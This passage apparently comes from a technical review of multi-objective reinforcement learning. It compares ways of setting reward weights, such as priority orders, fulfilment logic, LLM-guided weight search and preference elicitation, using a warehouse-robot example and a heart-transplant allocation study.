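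Learning policies for all weights need not take far more data than learning a policy for one set of weights. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies weighted-sum rewards when the learner can sample the result of any action in any state. For a single reward, the data needed grows as S·A·H³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of the task and ε the permitted loss. A simple method that covers a fine grid of weights increases the data needed by a factor proportional to the number of goals.

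One neural network can replace the list of policies if it takes the weights as an additional input. But with a weighted sum, the network has to reproduce every abrupt switch. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid these switches by maximising a different function of the component returns:

u = −τ·ln Σ_k exp(w_k·(I_k − J_k)/τ)

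where I_k is an upper limit on the return J_k, and τ controls the smoothing. When τ is small, this amounts to minimising the largest weighted shortfall, w_k·(I_k − J_k). For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each set of positive weights has exactly one best combination of returns. This combination is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, provided that no weight falls below a fixed positive minimum.

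Suppose the upper limits are the robot's best available returns (0.95, 0.90 and 0.50) and τ is close to zero. If the robot is careful in a share p of shifts, the weighted shortfalls are 0.20·(1 − p)·w1 for safety and 0.50·p·w2 for speed. The best p makes these two shortfalls equal. When the judgement of safety against speed falls from 3 to 2, the best p drops from 53% to 46%, whereas under the weighted sum it drops from 100% to 0%.

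This smoothness comes from mixing the two policies, so the objections to randomising over safety apply here too. The weights now multiply shortfalls from an ideal and are no longer exchange rates. A judgement of 3, which used to make the robot always careful, now makes it careful about half the time. On eight test tasks, the neural-network version had the best average rank for the range of trade-offs it covered, but the proofs do not extend to neural networks.

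### Minimum requirements and priority orders

The designer can set a minimum for a goal instead of an exchange rate. Suppose the robot must have a safety return of at least c and should otherwise be as fast as possible. If it has to follow one of its two policies, any c above 0.75 and up to 0.95 makes it choose the careful one. The judgement of safety against speed no longer matters, and c can vary within this range without changing the policy. But raising c from 0.75 to 0.76 switches the policy, and no policy satisfies a c above 0.95.

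If the robot may randomise, it needs to be careful in a fraction (c − 0.75)/0.20 of shifts. Raising safety by 0.01 then lowers speed by 0.025. This is the same ratio, 2.5, at which the weighted sum switched policies. The trade-off still exists, but the designer now sets it by choosing an acceptable number of collisions, which other people can understand and check.

A priority order requires even less information, because the designer only has to rank the goals. If safety strictly outranks speed, the smallest gain in safety would justify any loss of speed, so practical methods add margins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, HERON, which compares two trajectories on the most important signal first. If they differ by more than a margin, the better one wins. Otherwise, HERON moves on to the next signal.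 A reward model learns from many such comparisons, and the agent trains on that model.

They tested HERON on simulated traffic lights with six signals, such as queue length and waiting time. They compared it with a weighted sum in which each weight was a fixed fraction of the one before. A perfectly consistent designer who judges each signal to be the same number of times as important as the next would get these weights from the eigenvector. HERON's agents scored higher than agents trained with the best such weights, and even than agents trained directly on the reward used for scoring. HERON's agents also coped better when the cars' speed changed halfway through training, because comparisons do not depend on a signal's scale as weights do. Changing which signal came second in the ranking changed the agents' behaviour as intended.

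The policy this approach chooses depends on the margins. When safety ranks first for the robot, a safety margin of 0.19 favours the careful policy and a margin of 0.21 favours the fast one. Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to the signal's standard deviation in the collected data, so the margins depend on which policies produced those data.

Margins can make preferences circular. Suppose the margins are 0.15 for safety and 0.10 for speed, and the moderate policy has returns of 0.84 for safety and 0.72 for speed. The moderate policy beats the careful one because their safety returns differ by less than the margin and the moderate policy is faster. The fast policy beats the moderate one for the same reason. But the careful policy beats the fast one, because their safety returns differ by 0.20, which exceeds the margin. No reward can reproduce all three results.

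*Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) replaces weights with logical formulas. The designer expresses each goal as a degree of fulfilment from 0 to 1. An "and" combines two goals by a power mean, which can range from the geometric mean to the minimum, so the less fulfilled goal has more influence. To give safety priority over speed, the designer adds an offset δ to speed, which turns its fulfilment f into (f + δ)/(1 + δ). Speed is then treated as largely fulfilled already, and the agent concentrates on safety until safety reaches a level that depends on δ. The paper's algorithm learned with up to 500% better sample efficiency than Soft Actor Critic, a standard method, but that result measures the speed of learning, not the stability of the policy.

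Here the choice of policy can depend on how the designer defines fulfilment. Suppose the robot must be both safe and fast, and its overall fulfilment is the lower of the two degrees of fulfilment. If the designer uses the returns themselves as degrees of fulfilment, the careful policy scores 0.40 and the fast one 0.75, so the fast policy is chosen. If the designer instead treats a safety return of 0.70 as complete failure, the fast policy's safety fulfilment falls to 0.17, below the careful policy's 0.40, and the careful policy is chosen. The choice switches when complete failure is set at a safety return of 0.58.

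Requirements can also guide an automatic search for weights. In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model numerical requirements for underwater vehicles that collect data, such as zero collisions. In each round, the model proposed five sets of weights, then adjusted them using summaries of the training results. When the energy weight started 500 times too large, the search met the requirements after an average of 5.2 rounds with GPT-4o and 8.6 with the smaller GPT-4o mini. These averages come from five repetitions on one task.

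An error of that size is easy to notice because the vehicles fail at their task. With a judgement of either 2 or 3, however, the vehicles may meet every requirement, and then the search has no basis for choosing between the two. The weights it finds produce acceptable behaviour but may not reflect the designer's priorities.

### Asking about outcomes

The designer often does not need precise weights. Regan and Boutilier simulated users who answered whether a particular reward exceeded a given value. Their method asked about rewards that had a large effect on the current best policy or on its strongest rival. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the ranges of possible reward values still had 67.8% of their original total width. Another strategy, which always asked about the reward with the widest range,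 left only 15.6% of that width but reduced the regret more slowly.

To choose between the robot's two policies, the designer only needs to say whether they would prefer collisions in 5% of shifts with a speed return of 0.40, or in 25% of shifts with a speed return of 0.90. The answer shows whether the safety weight should be more or less than 2.5 times the speed weight. This answer may not be enough if a third policy becomes available.

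*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* builds a complete procedure around such comparisons. The designer first asks why each goal matters until only fundamental goals remain. Avoiding tolls, for example, becomes minimising cost. The designer then uses a diagram of causes and effects to remove redundant measures. Redundancy is also a problem for pairwise judgements, because a reward that penalises both hard braking and collisions may count safety twice, whatever ratio the designer states. Finally, a person compares pairs of invented trajectories. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining weights, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

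The answers never conflict, because each question divides the weights that are still possible, and either answer leaves some of them. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it also means that one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right weights without any later answer revealing the mistake. The framework lacks the redundancy of a pairwise matrix, so a designer using it should repeat a few questions. The procedure has a mathematical guarantee for consistent answers, but it has not been tested with real users.

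Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on people in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. The US scoring system for donor lungs, which is also under consideration for hearts, takes its weights from AHP comparisons of patient attributes. The researchers object that such comparisons confuse means with ends, and ask instead which results the whole system should achieve. Participants saw two possible sets of results, described by six measures such as life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and distance travelled. They could choose one or answer that it was too close to call.

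The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, each needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 39.8. Each then made ten more comparisons as a test. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers. If a prediction also counts as correct when the two options differ by no more than 0.1 in utility, accuracy rises to 91.2%, so most errors involved options with nearly equal utility.

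The method is designed to find each person's weights to within 0.05, but it guarantees this only when their answers contain no errors. In simulations where errors shifted the comparison by up to 0.1, the distance from the true weights stayed below 0.35, a much weaker result. Asking about outcomes makes the questions more concrete but does not remove the noise in people's answers.

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019. They tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year and compared it with an ideal policy with access to future data.

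| | Current policy | Most life years first | New policy | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of ideal utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy does much better than the current one, but the comparison favours it because it was trained to optimise the same measure used to evaluate it. The second column is more informative about weights. Its policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years and ignores the other five goals, yet it reaches 92% of the ideal utility. As with the robot, very different priorities reduce total value only slightly but clearly change one component, here the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. The test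 did not include a policy based on AHP weights, so it cannot show which way of asking leads to better decisions.

The average weights also hide disagreement between participants. Survival on the waiting list had a mean weight of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients had a mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. When people disagree this much, the designer can keep their views separate. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people whose comparisons of trajectories suggest similar weights and train one policy for each group. They have tested this only on simulated societies, and the designer of a warehouse with one robot would still have to choose which group's policy to use.
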